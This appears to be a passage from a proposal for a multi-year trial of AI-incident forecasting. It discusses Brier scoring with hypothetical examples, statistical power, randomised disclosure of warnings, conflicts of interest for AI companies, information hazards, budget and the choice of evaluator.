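On 30 September the team gives a 30% chance that an attack carried out largely by AI will disrupt a hospital in a G20 country for at least two hours between October and December. Such attacks occurred in one of the previous eight quarters, so the baseline with Laplace's correction is (1 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 20%.

On 14 December ransomware forces an Italian hospital to cancel a day's appointments. News reports don't mention AI. In February 2028 the national cybersecurity agency announces that an AI agent found the flaw and broke in. The adjudicators review the evidence on 31 March and both say yes. The team's Brier score is 0.49 and the baseline's is 0.64.

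If the evaluator had resolved the question on 31 December, the answer would have been no, and the baseline would have scored better than the team (0.04 against 0.09). RAND resolved its question on the day it closed, and every condition, apparently including attribution to a state, had to be met by then. An attack in June that investigators traced to a government in August wouldn't have counted. RAND also accepted any credible report that called an attack "AI-enabled" or something similar, so the result could depend heavily on a journalist's wording. The trial should require a statement from the victim, a government or a security firm about what the AI did.

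### A severe event

Also on 30 June 2027, the team gives a 5% chance that a single AI incident will kill at least 50 people in the following year. The baseline is 3%, roughly the annual chance implied by the median expert's answers on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The panel's question also counted $100 billion in damage. No such incident occurs, and at the end of 2028 the evaluator records Brier scores of 0.0025 for the team and 0.0009 for the baseline.

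The team has lost, but three years in a row without the disaster would favour a probability of 3% over one of 5% by odds of only 1.06 to 1. If the disaster happened in one of the three years, the odds would favour 5% by about 1.6 to 1.

A very low Brier score on a question about an unlikely disaster can look like great skill. On Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), about AI cyberattacks before 2025, the community forecast was 0.5% and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.000025. Someone who automatically answered 0% to every alarming question would have scored a perfect 0 on this one.

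The evaluator should therefore publish severe-event scores without ranking the teams. It can still report a serious mistake at once, such as a team giving 0.01% to a disaster that then happens. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that a single earthquake can refute a model that gave it zero probability, while a favourable verdict may have to wait until the forecast period ends.

### What one year and three years could show

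Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 in the Brier score with 80% power requires about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts, and detecting 0.01 requires about four times as many. The trial's moderate questions would produce 120 outcomes in one year and 360 in three years.

But questions from the same quarter will share causes. If the correlation between the gains on any two of them is 0.05, the 360 outcomes carry as much information as about 147 independent ones, and the 120 as much as 49. On otherwise similar assumptions, the trial could then detect an advantage of about 0.05 after one year and 0.03 after three. If a fifth of the questions resolve yes, always stating the base rate scores 0.16, so a team would have to improve on that score by about a third for the trial to detect its advantage in the first year, and by about a fifth by the third year.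 Good forecasters might manage a fifth, but a third seems ambitious.

So after one year the organisers could identify teams that were badly miscalibrated, and perhaps one that was outstanding at forecasting the database. They would also know how often the adjudicators disagree, how much counts change between snapshots and how many questions nobody can settle. Those results would justify the first year even if every comparison of forecasters were inconclusive.

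After three years, the trial could show with some confidence whether the combined forecast has a sizeable advantage over base rates on moderate events, and whether that advantage lasted through several generations of AI models. It could also show whether teams that forecast monthly counts well also forecast moderate events well. With 15 teams, a rank correlation above about 0.5 between the two sets of scores would be hard to attribute to chance. A correlation near zero would be a good reason not to choose forecasters of serious incidents by their record on database counts. The trial would still not show how well anyone forecasts severe events.

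### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast that prevents an incident looks like a false alarm. Muthiah and colleagues recognised that if a government responds to people's grievances in time, organisers may cancel a protest or fewer people may come. They considered this a benefit of forecasting, but EMBERS would have scored an alert for a cancelled protest as a failure, and they don't estimate how often this happened.

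Publicity can also raise an incident count. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog saying that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* called the post a study in a headline. A public forecast of a surge in deepfake fraud could similarly prompt journalists to look for cases, and their stories would become entries in the database.

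Sealing the forecasts prevents both effects, but it also keeps warnings from people who could use them. Randomised disclosure is a compromise. Whenever the combined forecast for a moderate event is at least twice the baseline, the custodian's software chooses at random, with equal odds, between keeping the forecast sealed and having the custodian privately warn the companies or agencies that could act.

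The statistician then measures skill only on forecasts that stayed sealed, and counts each high forecast twice to make up for the ones the custodian disclosed. This doesn't bias the scores, because disclosure depends only on the forecast and the coin flip, not on what happened afterwards.

The coin also makes it possible to test whether warnings work. Suppose the custodian discloses 40 warnings in three years and keeps 40 sealed. If 6 of the disclosed events happen and 12 of the sealed ones do, warnings seem to have halved the rate, but luck alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

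The custodian should not decide at random whether to share a forecast when lives are at stake. The custodian would share every forecast that gives a severe event a high probability, and any forecast based on evidence of a specific plot. The statistician would report the scores for these forecasts separately.

### Companies as subject, source and forecaster

A company such as OpenAI could be the subject of a question, the only source of evidence for answering it, and one of the forecasters. It might already know the answer, and it could improve its score by not announcing an incident it had called unlikely.

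The trial would be hard to run without the companies. Sidhu and colleagues note that regulations and standards mostly make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI responsible for monitoring it. In slides for the NIST workshop, McGregor adds that companies need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but that product liability makes this politically difficult, presumably because the catalogue could help someone sue them.

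Companies could enter the trial in a separate ranking, but not on questions about their own products or questions that their own announcements would settle. A forecast based on an employee's inside knowledge may be very useful to the public, but it isn't evidence of forecasting skill. The evaluator should also ask companies to deposit dated incident logs, including cases they haven't published. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck for the NIST workshop from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes formal reports to authorities from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The logs would fit better in that exchange, because the legal definitions of a reportable incident leave out many moderate events.

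Funding creates less obvious conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied free use of their models for Metaculus's spring tournament. That is fairly harmless for questions about elections, but a trial that may have to rule on those companies' own incidents should pay for its models. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) offers the AI Incident Database's sponsors "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to its data. A sponsor could forecast a monthly count after seeing part of it, so the organisers should bar any team with early access to a database from questions about that database.

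### Systems that don't last

A forecasting system may be obsolete before it has built up a record, so the trial's main score is for the team, which can replace its system on any issue date if it logs the change. The team's record is also more relevant to someone hiring a forecaster in 2030, who will get whatever system the team is using by then.

Each AI team would also give the evaluator a copy of its first version, to run unchanged on every later question. Earthquake scientists did something similar when they kept scoring the original California forecasts, unaltered, after the planned five years were over. FutureSearch's agents cost at most $0.55 a question in its 2026 backtest, so 240 forecasts a year would cost about $130.

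Both versions answer the same questions, so comparing them shows whether an upgrade helped. An upgrade may not help. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that in a pilot study of Italian earthquakes, some newer ground-shaking models did no better than older ones, despite using more data.

Companies retire commercial models, and an evaluator can't run a model that its owner has switched off. Teams can avoid this problem by building their first version on an open-weight model, but the system may be weaker. An old version may also get worse as its training data ages. Any decline would be worth measuring because it would show how quickly a track record goes out of date.

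### Forecasts that could help attackers

Muthiah and colleagues concede that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse protest forecasts. They argue that the right safeguard is transparent and accountable government, "not outlawing science", but that safeguard is of little help in the countries where the abuse would be worst. They also suggest that forecasts might help some dictatorships give way peacefully, because dictators often lack credible information about what citizens feel. That is possible, but a police chief could use the same forecast to decide which square to close, and they offer no evidence about which use is more likely.

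With AI misuse, the reader to guard against is more likely to be a criminal. An attacker would probably learn nothing from a 30% forecast of an attack on a hospital, but might learn from the reasons behind it which type of software is vulnerable. The custodian would publish the probabilities once the outcome is final, and could hold back dangerous reasons for another year, or until somebody has fixed the flaw. Each team seals its reasons in a separate file because, with a single hash for everything, nobody could verify the probabilities without seeing the reasons too.

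Delaying publication could easily become a way to hide embarrassing reasoning, so an outside reviewer should approve each delay. The custodian should also publish a running count of the files it is holding back.

### What it would cost

EMBERS's contract of over $15 million is a useful upper reference point, but it mostly reflects the cost of building a forecaster. According to the Virginia Tech flyer, the money supported a team from several universities, a children's hospital and two companies to forecast disease outbreaks, political crises and elections as well as protests. MITRE's work was separate. Its analysts and managers spent 258 to 358 hours a week on the list of protests, or $1.0 million to $1.4 million a year at an assumed $75 an hour.

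The AI trial would pay for the test and leave the teams to fund their own systems. A rough annual budget might be:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four full-time staff, at $200,000 each with overheads | $800,000 |
| Fees for question writers and adjudicators | $100,000 |
| Storage, security and an outside audit | $50,000 |
| Payments to the incident databases | $50,000 |
| Prizes | $174,000 |
| Total | $1,174,000 |

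The prizes match those of three four-month Metaculus tournaments, at $58,000 each. Three years would cost about $3.5 million. Preparation and settling the last questions would add $600,000, for a total of $4.1 million, a little over a quarter of the EMBERS contract. The staff costs are guesses, and a year with many disputed incidents could easily require more people.

The trial would pay the databases because it would depend on them. McGregor writes that the AI Incident Database has always had a tight budget and that its hosting costs jumped in December 2025. In November, users had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. He also doubts that philanthropic money suits long-term maintenance. It may better suit a trial with a fixed end, and the W. M. Keck Foundation funded the start of the earthquake testing centres.

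### Who could be the evaluator

NIST has experience getting companies to agree on definitions, and the trial could borrow the two categories it has proposed: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. But McGregor points out that governments use AI extensively, so a government evaluator would sometimes have to rule on incidents involving its own government. MITRE is a more obvious choice because it evaluated EMBERS, though it would need to keep the trial separate from its work for government agencies.

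An AI security institute could see evidence that outsiders can't. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, so officials may learn of an event months before the public does. But an evaluator that relies on secret reports can't fully explain its decisions. These institutes also often depend on AI companies for early access to models, and might hesitate to rule against those companies.

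Universities are more independent and better at publishing everything, but they may lack staff for routine work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared ratings of ten incidents by the tracker's language model with a consensus of human experts. The researchers see the pilot as groundwork for a larger study. They will need one, because even agreement on nine of the ten incidents would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

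Forecasting organisations know the most about writing questions and scoring answers, but they also have their own forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, for example, already forecasts AI harm and losses from cybercrime, so it would be a natural entrant. The institute shouldn't score its own panel.

A university is probably the best choice, with MITRE or a similar organisation contracted to compile the events and a forecasting organisation helping to write the questions. Any organisation that takes one of these jobs should agree not to enter the trial. It might therefore be better for the Forecasting Research Institute not to take one, because its LEAP panel may be more useful to the trial as a competitor.
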